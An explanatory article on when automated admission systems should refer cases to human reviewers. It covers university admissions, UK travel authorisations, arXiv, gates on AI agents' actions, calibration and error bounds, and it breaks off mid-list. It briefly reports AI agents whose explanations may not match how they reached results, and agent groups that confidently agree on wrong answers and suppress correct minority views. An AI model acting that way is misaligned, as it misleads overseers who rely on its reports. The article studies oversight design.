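# When Automated Admission Systems Should Refer Cases to Human Reviewers

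## What automated admission is and why some cases go to people

Automated admission is a decision by software to let a person, document, claim or action into an institution because it meets written requirements. The institution may be a university, a border authority, a research archive, or a company on whose computers an AI agent works. The protocol lists the requirements and the evidence that counts for each. A protocol for university applicants might require a grade average of at least 2.5 and accept only an official transcript as proof. Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a human reviewer, who decides it.

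A protocol admits a case only if it meets every requirement, whereas a score lets a strong point make up for a weak one. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply a strict protocol to the publication of claims that AI helped to produce. They set six obligations, including sound evidence and a person's authorisation of the exact version to be published. Failing any one of them blocks publication, and so does any obligation the system cannot verify. The drawback of this strictness is that each added requirement is another check that may be inconclusive.

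### Four settings

Universities admit some students automatically. Under California State University's *CSU Direct Admission Program for School Districts and High Schools*, the university identifies eligible students from their academic data and notifies them of their admission to participating campuses. One of these campuses, San Bernardino, requires a set list of high-school courses and a grade average of at least 2.5. Software can also have a much smaller role. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describes an AI model that only confirms a human reader's essay score.

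Travel authorisation is the largest of the four settings. According to its Home Office, the United Kingdom issued 24.8 million electronic travel authorisations (ETAs) between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and software grants the straightforward ones. The European Union has legislated for a similar scheme, ETIAS, which still had no launch date in October 2026 (Rowland, 2026, *ETIAS*).

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal's peer review, uses a lighter check. According to its page *Volunteer Moderators*, volunteer experts look over the submissions, and if one looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online.

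For AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, the case is an action the agent proposes. A familiar check is the prompt where a user approves a coding agent's next command. In *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, Felix B. (2026) proposed a stricter check that the agent could neither bypass nor operate itself, under the rule "No admission = no execution". The proposal was one person's working draft that expired in November 2026.

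### Two reasons to escalate

Some cases go to a person because a check returns an unclear verdict, meaning it cannot show whether the case meets a requirement. Others go because of their institutional consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision would do to the institution and those who rely on it, including harm that is hard to undo.

Both reasons appear in the Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), the instructions for caseworkers who handle ETAs. Caseworkers see an application only if software cannot satisfactorily establish the applicant's identity, if potentially adverse information turns up, or if the applicant has declared a crime or involvement in war crimes, terrorism or extremism. If the passport and photograph leave the applicant's identity in doubt, the verdict is unclear. An application that declares a two-year prison sentence from a British court also goes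 to a caseworker, even though the verdict is clear, since the rules require refusal for any sentence of 12 months or more.

Designers of systems for AI agents also single out uncertain and high-stakes cases for closer review. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents report a task as complete and a separate verifier, which can read the work but not change it, admits or blocks the report. The system reserves its deepest level of scrutiny for "high-risk or ambiguous tasks". In *Position*, Mo (2026) argues that human review cannot keep pace with the output of AI research agents. Mo would call in a person when an agent's confidence drops below a set level and require full human evaluation for high-stakes claims. Neither work shows that such routing catches more errors. Mo reports no trial of the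 scheme, and only 17 of the about 1,800 checks in Nguyen and Tran's log come from production use.

The two reasons call for different remedies. An unclear verdict comes from the evidence or the wording of a rule, so once the applicant sends the missing page or the institution rewrites the rule, the software can decide the case without a reviewer. But a paper about drug doses will be just as dangerous to patients if its data are false, no matter what else its author sends.

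The automated check measures its own uncertainty, but the stakes have to be determined from facts about the case, such as its subject or the sum of money involved. A system that refers cases to people only when its confidence is low will therefore admit high-stakes cases that it gets wrong with high confidence.

The threshold for referring a case should be based on the expected loss from an automated decision, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Uncertainty and high stakes are still separate reasons for referral because they give the reviewer different work. The reviewer of an unclear case has to settle a question, while the reviewer of a clear but weighty one has to look for a mistake that the software had no sign of, or take responsibility for the decision. The invented cases in the table show how the two kinds of referral differ.

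| Case | Example | Sensible route |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, little at stake | A routine paper arrives with every required file in order | Software admits it |
| Clear but weighty | An AI agent has the right permissions and a valid instruction to erase a company's customer records | A person with authority over the records confirms before the command runs |
| Unclear but trivial | Software cannot tell which of two neighbouring subject headings fits a paper | The author chooses, or the system applies a default; no reviewer |
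| Unclear and weighty | A traveller shares a name with a terrorism suspect, but the birth dates differ | A reviewer investigates, and the traveller gets no authorisation until then |

Few people would dispute the first and last rows. Referring clear but weighty cases is harder to defend, because a reviewer who finds everything in order week after week has little reason to keep looking closely. Unclear but trivial cases each seem reasonable to refer to a person, but together they can fill a queue.

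### Outcomes besides admission and refusal

An unclear verdict means that the evidence did not settle the case, and the institution still has to decide what to do with it. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial AI agents, has a gate that accepts a claim if every required check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if no check proves a violation but a required one cannot finish. Someone has to decide in advance what happens after an abstention, and refusal is only one option.

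Asking for more evidence may be the option that takes the least work for reviewers, because it moves the work to the applicant, who often has the answer already. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), officials who find an ETIAS application insufficient will be able to request further documents from a fixed list, and the traveller will have ten days to supply them. Such a request does not help when the evidence does not exist or when the doubt is about what the rule means.

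An institution can also admit a case provisionally and finish checking later. California State University, Northridge, may offer places to students before it has verified that they meet every requirement. In CSUN's *Provisional Admission*, the university reserves the right to rescind the offer after evaluating the final transcript, and to cancel the student's financial aid, housing contract and course registration. This would be hard on a student who has already moved to campus. Provisional admission works best where reversing the decision does little harm to anyone involved. It is no use for an agent's request to send money abroad, because the money may not be recoverable.

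Escalation, the remaining outcome, takes time, so the case needs a status while it waits. At arXiv, a paper goes "on hold" if there is a technical problem or moderators need longer to consider the content. Most holds end within 48 hours, according to the help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*. An agent's action must not happen while its case is waiting. Felix B.'s draft treats a timeout or a missing reply as a denial.

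### Two kinds of error

A false admission is a case admitted despite failing the protocol, and a false refusal is a case refused despite satisfying it. Refusing a brilliant paper because it lacks a required file is therefore not a false refusal. If that result seems absurd, the fault is in the requirement, and the remedy is to change it for everyone.

The two errors are seldom equally serious. A traveller who wrongly receives an ETA still needs permission to enter on arrival in Britain, so a border officer may notice the mistake. A traveller who is wrongly refused one has no right of appeal or administrative review. The scheme reflects this difference, since software may grant an ETA but may not refuse one. The Home Office promises in *Electronic travel authorisation*, a privacy notice for applicants, that a trained officer or caseworker will always take "complex or adverse decisions".

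Gates for AI agents tend to do the opposite. Nguyen and Tran's system blocks a report of completed work, without involving a person, if the evidence is weak or a verification was skipped. This is presumably because a blocked agent loses some time but can try again, while other people may start to build on work that the system wrongly accepted as finished.

False refusals are also easier to find. A person wrongly refused has a reason to complain, whereas a false admission may go unnoticed until it does harm. An institution that judges its system by complaints will therefore tend to miss false admissions.

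### What a reviewer adds

Referring a case to a human reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer brings something the software lacked. Often this is knowledge of facts outside the file, such as that a school has closed and its transcripts now come from another office. Reviewers also interpret rules in situations the rule-makers did not foresee, such as whether recorded interviews count as "data" under a requirement to share data. They may also have authority that the institution has chosen not to give to software, including the power to refuse someone or waive a requirement.

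Accountability is another reason to send some cases to people, and Mo gives it particular weight. Colleagues can question a human scientist and exclude one who commits misconduct. An AI agent has no career or reputation to lose, and its explanation of its work may not match how it reached the result. The ETIAS regulation similarly holds officials accountable by requiring the staff member who assesses an applicant's risk to record the justification for the decision in the file.

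A reviewer need not have all of these powers. The Home Office forbids its ETA caseworkers to use discretion, and they must refuse anyone who does not meet the suitability requirements. But they still contribute by investigating adverse information and judging whether it reaches the threshold for refusal. A reviewer who has the same file as the software and cannot find out more or decide differently can only sign off the software's decision and delay it.

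### An invented archive

Consider an invented research archive that receives 1,000 submissions a week. Its protocol has five requirements, and software checks every submission against them. Of the 1,000 submissions, 900 are routine and 100 are high-consequence, for instance because doctors might act on the findings before other researchers have examined them. The archive employs three reviewers with 20 review hours each per week, and a proper examination takes 18 minutes a case. Reviewer capacity, the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time, follows directly:

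3 reviewers × 20 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 18 minutes per case = 200 cases a week.

Examining all 1,000 submissions properly would take 300 hours, but the reviewers have only 60. If they split that time evenly, each paper would get 3.6 minutes, a fifth of what a proper examination needs. If the archive instead sends every high-consequence submission to a reviewer, the reviewers will still have time to examine 100 of the 900 routine ones.

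The same pressure exists at real archives such as arXiv, where the number of submissions held for review after a quality-assurance tool or a moderator flags them has risen faster than the rejection rate. Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that the increase "puts a major strain on both the staff and the volunteer moderators".

Each submission referred to a person uses reviewer time that other cases need. Referring every doubtful submission therefore affects all of the week's cases, even if it looks cautious for any single one. If a reviewer spends 18 minutes on a routine paper's subject heading, that time is unavailable for a drug trial. Once the week's 200 reviews are used up, the next doubtful case must either wait or take time from the review of another.

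## Deciding whether a requirement is met, unmet or unclear

How many cases turn out to be doubtful depends partly on how the institution words its requirements. Suppose the invented archive requires that "the data behind the paper are available". Software can check this consistently only if the protocol defines what meets the requirement and what fails it, and leaves everything else as unclear:

- Met: the link in the paper opens, and the files behind it match the paper's description.
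- Unmet: the authors write that they will not share the data.
- Unclear: anything else, such as a link that times out or a repository that asks for a password.

The wording should also cover missing information. If a paper has no statement about its data, the archive could treat the requirement as unmet or unclear, but it has to make the same choice for every submission.

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes a similar task, in which AI models check patients' records against the entry criteria of clinical trials. The labels include "met", "not met" and "insufficient", which means that required information is missing or unresolved. "Insufficient" describes the evidence rather than the software's confidence, so the software may be almost certain that this label is correct, for example when a form lacks a signature. Some criteria also have the label "not applicable",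 which an archive would need too, because a rule about patients' consent does not apply to a paper in pure mathematics.

A check that allows only yes or no cannot show when the answer is uncertain. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model to answer only "met" or "not met". One criterion is past or current drug abuse. A record that never mentions drugs and one in which a doctor has ruled out drug abuse would both come back as "not met", so someone reading the results could not tell them apart.

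Human raters lose information in the same way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare making raters pick one answer with letting them mark every answer they find reasonable. If a rater finds both yes and no defensible, the forced choice records only the one they happened to pick. Adding "maybe", and telling raters to use it when both answers are defensible, recovers the missing information.

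### Getting software to answer "unclear"

Language models often fail to choose "unclear" even when it is an option. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested models on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset for which annotators had judged the evidence to be conflicting. When the only options were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", the models chose "supported" or "refuted" for at least 84% of the claims. With "conflicting" as a fourth option, a panel of three models still did so for 19%, and four newer models tested individually did so for 21% to 48%.

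Those lower figures came from a prompt that explained when to use "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the claims. A protocol should therefore define "unclear" as carefully as "met", with examples.

It may also help to ask separately whether the evidence conflicts. When Xu asked two of the models this in a fresh session, they answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had earlier decided one way or the other. Making the models list the evidence for and against before giving a verdict worked less well. It reduced errors in three of the four models but left about half of the wrongly decided claims uncorrected, and it led the strongest model to label some one-sided evidence as conflicting.

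Software can also reach a definite verdict when the relevant evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test on 300 claims that replaced the relevant evidence with passages gathered for other claims. A small model still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims. Of those verdicts, 27 matched the reference answer, so a test that counts only correct answers would have counted them as successes. An institution can run a similar test by removing a required document from complete files and counting how often the software still marks the requirement as met or unmet.

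*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) warns that a model offered "yes", "no" and "unsure" may mark everything "unsure". Requiring a specific reason for each unclear verdict makes this easier to notice.

### Combining the checks

A system should admit a case that meets every applicable requirement, refuse one that fails any of them, and leave the rest unresolved. Because one unmet requirement is enough for refusal, nobody needs to chase a missing document for a paper that already fails another requirement. The institution may still want a person to issue the refusal, as the Home Office does for ETAs.

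*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a system of AI agents that search for better algorithms and new mathematical results. Each proposed result must pass a series of gates that test, for example, whether it is correct and whether a second run reproduces it. A gate returns pass, fail or unresolved. If a technical breakdown prevents a required check, the result stays unresolved, and the system keeps the best result that has already passed.

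When Guo and colleagues removed the admission step, the system's average score on six machine-learning tasks fell from 77 to 40 on a relative scale of 0 to 100. This is evidence for having an admission step, but they did not test whether three verdicts work better than two. An admission step also cannot make up for a weak check, because a program that passes may still fail on inputs that the checker never tried.

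Averaging would give different results. A submission that meets four requirements and fails the fifth would average 0.8, as would one that meets three and is unclear on two, so any pass mark would treat them alike. Under the rule above, the archive refuses the first and seeks more information about the second.

Averaging also requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide the outcome. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is short and recommends a single option. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the two criteria it meets get more weight, and loses by the same margin if the two that the second answer meets get more. The written criteria contain no weights, so they support neither result.

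Pan and colleagues also tested whether language models would follow a rule for combining criteria. They gave six models the exact result of comparing two answers on each criterion and told them to declare no winner when the criteria conflicted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off or unavailable, the models picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model kept its choice after the two answers swapped places, it had followed a majority vote of the criteria, which the instructions expressly banned. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. These were not admission decisions, but the same lesson applies to admissions: a model can judge the individual requirements, and a few lines of ordinary code can combine the verdicts without error.

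### Five sources of doubt

The reason for an unclear verdict determines who can resolve it.

| Source of doubt | Remedy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Ask for it | The applicant |
| Conflicting evidence | Investigate | A reviewer |
| Vague requirement | Rule on its meaning and amend the protocol | Whoever owns the rule |
| Unfamiliar kind of case | Get an expert assessment | A specialist |
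| Failed check | Run it again | The software, then a technician |

A requirement can be unclear because information is missing, and expert judgment can't supply it. One criterion in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* is whether the patient has taken a dietary supplement other than vitamin D in the past two months. If the record says only "takes vitamins", a doctor can do no better than the software, but the patient can easily answer. The protocol should set a deadline for the answer and state what happens if none arrives.

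Xu points out that when evidence conflicts, nothing is missing, so gathering more of the same does not help. For example, a university that requires a grade average of 2.5 might receive two genuine transcripts for one applicant, showing 2.6 in June and 2.4 in July. Averaging them would give 2.5 and admit the student. But if a reviewer calls the school and learns that the July transcript corrected a recording error, the student does not meet the requirement. The reviewer had to investigate to find the useful new evidence, which was about the documents themselves.

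A vague requirement will keep producing doubtful cases until someone changes it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five language models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the scenarios. Rewriting rules made the judgments more consistent, much as government agencies clarify vague laws through regulations. But the models could all agree on a reading that the rule's author never intended, so the owner of the rule has to approve the new wording.

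Suppose a submission to the archive is based on 40 recorded interviews, and the authors share anonymised transcripts but not the recordings. One reviewer may accept this as sharing the data, and another may reject it the following week. The archive's editorial board should decide whether transcripts are enough and write the answer into the protocol. Software can then handle similar papers.

An admission system could test a case under each reading of an ambiguous requirement and consult the rule's owner only if the verdicts differ. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes software for checking AI-produced research. The software splits an ambiguous claim in two if one reading could be true and the other false. In a trial run, it refuted one reading and proved the other, which left the choice to the person responsible for the claim. *LabCompiler* (Li,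 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles ambiguity in written laboratory procedures. It repairs a vague instruction, such as adding "an appropriate amount" of a liquid, if the available evidence is enough to determine what the instruction means, and otherwise leaves it for a person to clarify.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to detect, because software may return a confident verdict on something its designers never considered. Suppose the archive receives its first proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Lean accepts the proof, so the formal statement is true, but it may differ from the statement in the paper. Eigner and colleagues mention a translation that turned "odd" into "prime" and still ran, and a default that assigns 0 to a quantity the author may have left undefined. Comparing the two statements takes someone who knows both Lean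 and the subject. The archive can catch such cases by listing the kinds of submission on which it has tested each check and returning "unclear" for any other kind.

A malfunction in the checking system doesn't show whether a case meets a requirement. Suppose a program submitted with a paper stops after ten hours. If it exceeded a time limit in the protocol, the requirement is unmet. If the archive's server crashed, the verdict is unclear and the software should run the check again. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction. The system must not repeat a check merely because the result was unwelcome, since enough attempts may produce a pass by chance. Xu allowed one retry, and only after a transmission error. In the main test of the four newer models, 21 of 1,140 requests needed a retry, and all 21 retries succeeded.

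Only conflicting evidence and unfamiliar cases routinely require someone to examine the case itself. The other three kinds should go to a reviewer only when the usual remedy has failed.

### Where automated evaluation of research software went wrong

Software-engineering conferences ask volunteers to examine artifacts, which are the programs and data that accompany papers. The volunteers award badges to artifacts that are available, functional or reusable. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called ArtifactCopilot to do this work and compared its badges with those of human reviewers on 60 artifacts. The badges matched 70.6% of the time.

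Wu and colleagues then classified the errors made by ArtifactCopilot and three general-purpose coding agents. Most were errors in interpreting evidence, and many occurred after the code had run. The agents misjudged whether an output supported a claim in the paper, or whether a demonstration showed that other people could reuse the software for something new.

Some of the errors still came from running the code. ArtifactCopilot's ratings matched the reviewers' 80.6% of the time, both on whether the software ran and on whether its output supported the paper. In several cases, it tried one documented way of starting a program, hit a technical fault and lowered the score, while another agent, Codex, got the program to work by trying other documented ways. ArtifactCopilot had in effect treated a failed check as an unmet requirement. This may help explain why it was right about nearly all the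 artifacts it rated functional but missed 29% of those the reviewers considered functional.

A protocol for research software should have one requirement that the program runs and another that its output supports the paper. The second is easier to check if authors must name the output that supports each main claim. Someone may still have to judge whether that output is good enough.

### When qualified people disagree

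The human reviewers had trouble with the same judgments. While developing their rules, Wu and colleagues had two people independently review 24 artifacts, and the two reviewers agreed on the badge for only 54.2%. One cause was that the rules did not make clear whether a "functional" artifact had to reproduce all of a paper's results or only a representative part. After the team clarified the rules, the same reviewers repeated the review and agreed on all 24. This is weak evidence that the clearer rules helped, because a third colleague had by then settled the disputed cases. The two reviewers' agreement on the 60 artifacts used to test ArtifactCopilot, a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, is stronger evidence.

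Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 submissions, each finds that 90 meet a requirement and 10 do not, and they agree on 86. Reviewers who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of submissions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

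Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each case, averaged over all cases and corrected for chance in the same way. If two of three reviewers find a requirement met and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees.

Experts do not always reach a high kappa. *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling for Scalable Patient-Trial Matching* (2026) uses a dataset in which two medical experts judged whether patients met 13 trial criteria and reached a kappa of only 0.54. The annotators of the fact-checking dataset that Xu used reached 0.62 across all verdicts. Xu cautions that an overall figure can hide much poorer agreement on a rare label such as "conflicting", which makes the error rates for that label less certain. For the same reason, an institution should measure agreement on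 "unclear" separately.

When qualified people disagree about a requirement, the outcome can depend on who reviews the case, and one reviewer's decision does not settle what the rule means. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters interpret the task differently, they make careless mistakes, or they have to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. To tell these causes apart, an institution can have two people independently judge a sample of cases and mark every answer they consider defensible. If they still disagree after carefully reviewing the cases again, the rule's owner needs to clarify it.

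The same problem affects the choice of software. Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five commercial models that rated whether comments were toxic. The usual method, which compares each model with a single "correct" human answer, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

### From 204 unclear submissions to 80 reviews

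In the invented archive, each of the five checks returns an unclear verdict for 5% of the 900 routine submissions. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five give a clear answer is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4%. The share with at least one unclear verdict is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%, or about 204 of 900 submissions.

Five checks that each seem reliable thus leave more than a fifth of the routine papers unresolved. Slightly fewer would need further work, because some would fail another requirement anyway. A sixth check of the same quality would add about 35 unclear papers a week. Halving the unclear rate of the existing five would reduce the weekly total from 204 to 107.

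Reviewing all 204 cases would take 61 hours, but the three reviewers have only 60 hours in total. The archive first asks submitters for missing evidence, which resolves 124 cases. Reviewing the remaining 80 takes 24 hours, and the reviewers have time for 100 routine papers after the high-consequence ones. If several of the 80 depend on the same vague requirement, a single ruling could resolve them.

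The total of 204 assumes that the checks are independent. If every unclear verdict comes from an unreadable file that affects all five checks, only 5% of submissions, or 45, are unclear. If no submission has more than one unclear verdict, the total is 25%, or 225. Checks that read the same files will tend to be unclear on the same submissions, so 204 is probably too high. But each unclear submission will then tend to have several open questions, and a request to the submitter has to cover all of them.

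Shared causes also make the workload uneven. A faulty file reader could lead to unclear verdicts for a whole day's submissions. The archive should repair it and rerun the checks before sending any of those submissions to reviewers. To plan for the workload without assuming that unclear verdicts are independent, the archive can count how many past submissions had at least one unclear verdict each week.

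## Estimating how likely an automated verdict is to be wrong

A check can also return a definite verdict that is wrong. At the invented archive, all five checks give a clear answer for about 696 of the 900 routine submissions each week, and some of those answers will be wrong. To find them, the archive needs a signal of how likely each verdict is to be wrong. To test whether the signal works, it also needs labelled cases, which are past cases where people have determined the correct verdict.

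### Calibration, coverage and the error rate

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a system assigns to its verdicts match how often those verdicts are right. If a system assigns a 90% probability of being right to each of 200 verdicts, about 180 of them should be right. If only 150 are, the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps across all probability levels, weighting each level by its number of cases.

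Well-calibrated probabilities may still be useless for choosing which cases to refer. Software that is right 97% of the time could state 97% for every verdict, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify the 3% that are wrong. AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

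A system can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on high-consequence cases. Suppose it states 97% confidence in every verdict on 900 routine cases and 100 high-consequence ones. If it is right on 891 of the routine cases and 79 of the others, it is right on 97% overall but wrong on about a fifth of the high-consequence cases. An institution should therefore measure calibration separately for those cases.

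Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides automatically. If the system refers every verdict below a certain probability to a person, raising that threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the cases it still decides. The two figures should be reported together, because a system can achieve a very low error rate by deciding only the easiest cases. The archive's reviewers can examine 200 of the 1,000 weekly submissions, so the system needs coverage of at least 80%. Whether the error rate at that coverage is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors.

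### Four signals and the errors they miss

The examples in the table are invented.

| Signal | When it triggers escalation | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The probability is below a threshold | Software misreads a consent form and states 99% |
| Agreement across runs or models | The verdicts differ | Every model mistakes simulated data for real measurements |
| Distance from past cases | The case resembles few earlier ones | A paper looks like hundreds of others but misstates a drug dose |
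| Comparison with a human reader | The two scores are far apart | Fluent writing impresses both the reader and the software |

A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the probability it assigns to the answer while generating it, or by asking it how confident it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested both methods by having models predict which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, but both kinds of probability were off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The numbers GPT-4 gave when asked barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.55. The probabilities from generation did somewhat better, at 0.64. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but an institution can find out only by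 testing them on its own cases.

Running the same model several times mainly shows how stable its answer is. A model that misunderstands a requirement will probably misunderstand it every time. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.1% of cases. If they always err on the same cases, all three will be wrong together in 10% of cases, and comparing their answers won't reveal any of the errors.

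Models share errors when they score essays. In a test of 18 models on 1,000 student essays, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that every model avoided the ends of the six-point scale. Essays that people scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people scored 1 got 2.15. Each model made few large errors, but the models tended to make them on the same essays. Comparing averages would not have revealed the problem in Kimi-K2.6, whose scores were only 0.01 points below the human scores on average. Shared errors can also depend on the kind of essay. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did.

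Letting the models discuss a case can make their verdicts less reliable. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, cites a study by Gu and colleagues that covered 3,600 medical cases and six systems in which several AI agents work together. Sometimes all the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer, and in 24% to 38% of cases the group suppressed a correct minority opinion. An institution that uses disagreement as a signal should therefore record each model's verdict before the models see one another's.

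Software can represent each case as a list of numbers and measure how far a new case lies from the nearest labelled past cases. This distance doesn't depend on the verdict, so it could flag the archive's first Lean proof even if every check passed it with high confidence. But many unusual papers satisfy the protocol, and referring them all would take up reviewers' time. A paper with a dangerous error can also look ordinary, since changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams adds only one character.

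Comparing an automated verdict with a human reader's adds a judgment from outside the software, but close agreement can be misleading. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers on 504 papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 for closeness to the average of a paper's human reviewers, while another human reviewer scored 0.84. Yet Claude's scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones with an AUROC of only 0.71. One possible reason is that a score near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone else's, so a reviewer can do well on closeness by avoiding extremes. The paper also cautions that agreement with people does not rule out a systematic bias in how models respond to language.

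### Virginia Tech's essay scoring

Virginia Tech uses disagreement between a person and an AI model to decide which application essays need another reader. Each applicant writes four short essays, each scored on a 12-point scale. Before the 2025–26 admissions cycle, two people scored each essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one AI model score it, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The AI only confirms scores, and admissions staff decide whom to admit.

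The university made the change because it was struggling to keep up with applications. It had received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places and had 200 essay readers (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrolment, estimated that the AI would save at least 8,000 hours. Reading four essays per applicant at two minutes each would take about 7,700 hours, so the estimate is plausible, although extra readings after disagreements would reduce the saving.

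The lower threshold does not by itself make the new system stricter, because a second person now reads an essay only if the AI disagrees with the first reader. Previously, two people read every essay. If a reader gives 5 to an essay that deserves 9, and the AI gives it 6, no second person reads it. The system works best if the AI and the reader make mistakes on different essays. Gecker reports that the model learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If it also learned from past readers' scores, it may have picked up their habits. The reader also has to score each essay without knowing the AI's score, or the two will agree too easily.

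Some evidence suggests that AI can extract useful information from such essays. Louis Hickman, who leads the university's research team, co-wrote *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. That study trained language models on 3,131 applicants' essays in which people had marked seven personal qualities. The models reproduced the human markings across demographic groups, and in a national sample of 309,594 applicants their scores helped predict who would graduate within six years. Graduation is a useful test because it does not depend on whether the software agrees with a reader. However, the study did not test the tool the university now uses.

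Reports on the 2025–26 cycle have focused on the speed of decisions and the number of students. Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported in January that thousands of students would get faster decisions because of AI, and named Virginia Tech among the colleges using it. In October 2026, Virginia Tech announced that it had met its enrolment goals with a first-year class of 7,495 from 58,052 applications.

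These results do not show whether the AI scored essays accurately. Judging that would require knowing how often the two scores differed by more than two points and which score the second reader then supported. Finding errors that the person and the AI shared would also require a new reader to score a random sample of the essays on which the two agreed.

### How much a sample of past cases can prove

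Suppose the invented archive has people recheck a random sample of 500 verdicts above some threshold, and they find 10 errors. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher, because the sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance. The one-sided 95% upper bound allows for this by taking the highest true rate at which a sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing 10 or fewer errors. Here that is about 3.4%, so the archive can be 95% confident of meeting a target of 5%, but not one of 3%.

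With 500 cases, the archive could meet the 3% target only if it found no more than 8 errors. If it checked 1,000 cases and again found that 2% were wrong, the upper bound would fall to about 2.9%, which would meet the target.

Finding no errors does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

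(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean sample of 300 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. At 18 minutes each, checking 3,000 cases would take 900 hours, or all three reviewers' time for 15 weeks. The archive therefore cannot realistically prove that its software almost never makes a dangerous mistake. This is a reason to send the most consequential cases to a person even when every signal looks good.

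These bounds hold only if the sample is random. A sample of cases that drew complaints, or that the software had already referred, would give a misleading rate. The bound for the whole sample also may not apply to a small group within it. If only 50 of the 500 cases are high-consequence and the software decided all 50 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is still about 6%. The estimate also depends on the verdicts of the people who recheck the cases, and they can be mistaken too.

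### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues used this kind of bound to decide when to rely on a language model's judgment. Their method is for choosing between two AI-written texts, but it could also be used to decide whether a requirement is met. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence by simulating several human annotators. The model judges the same pair of texts five times, each time after seeing five examples of one annotator's past choices. The verdict is the answer with the highest average probability, and that average is the confidence. If the five runs give the first text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the model chooses it with a confidence of 0.7.
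2. Collect labelled cases, usually 500 in their tests, and compare the model's verdicts with the majority choice of the human annotators.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold and calculate the upper bound on the error rate among the labelled cases above it. Keep lowering the threshold, and stop at the last one before the bound exceeds the target.
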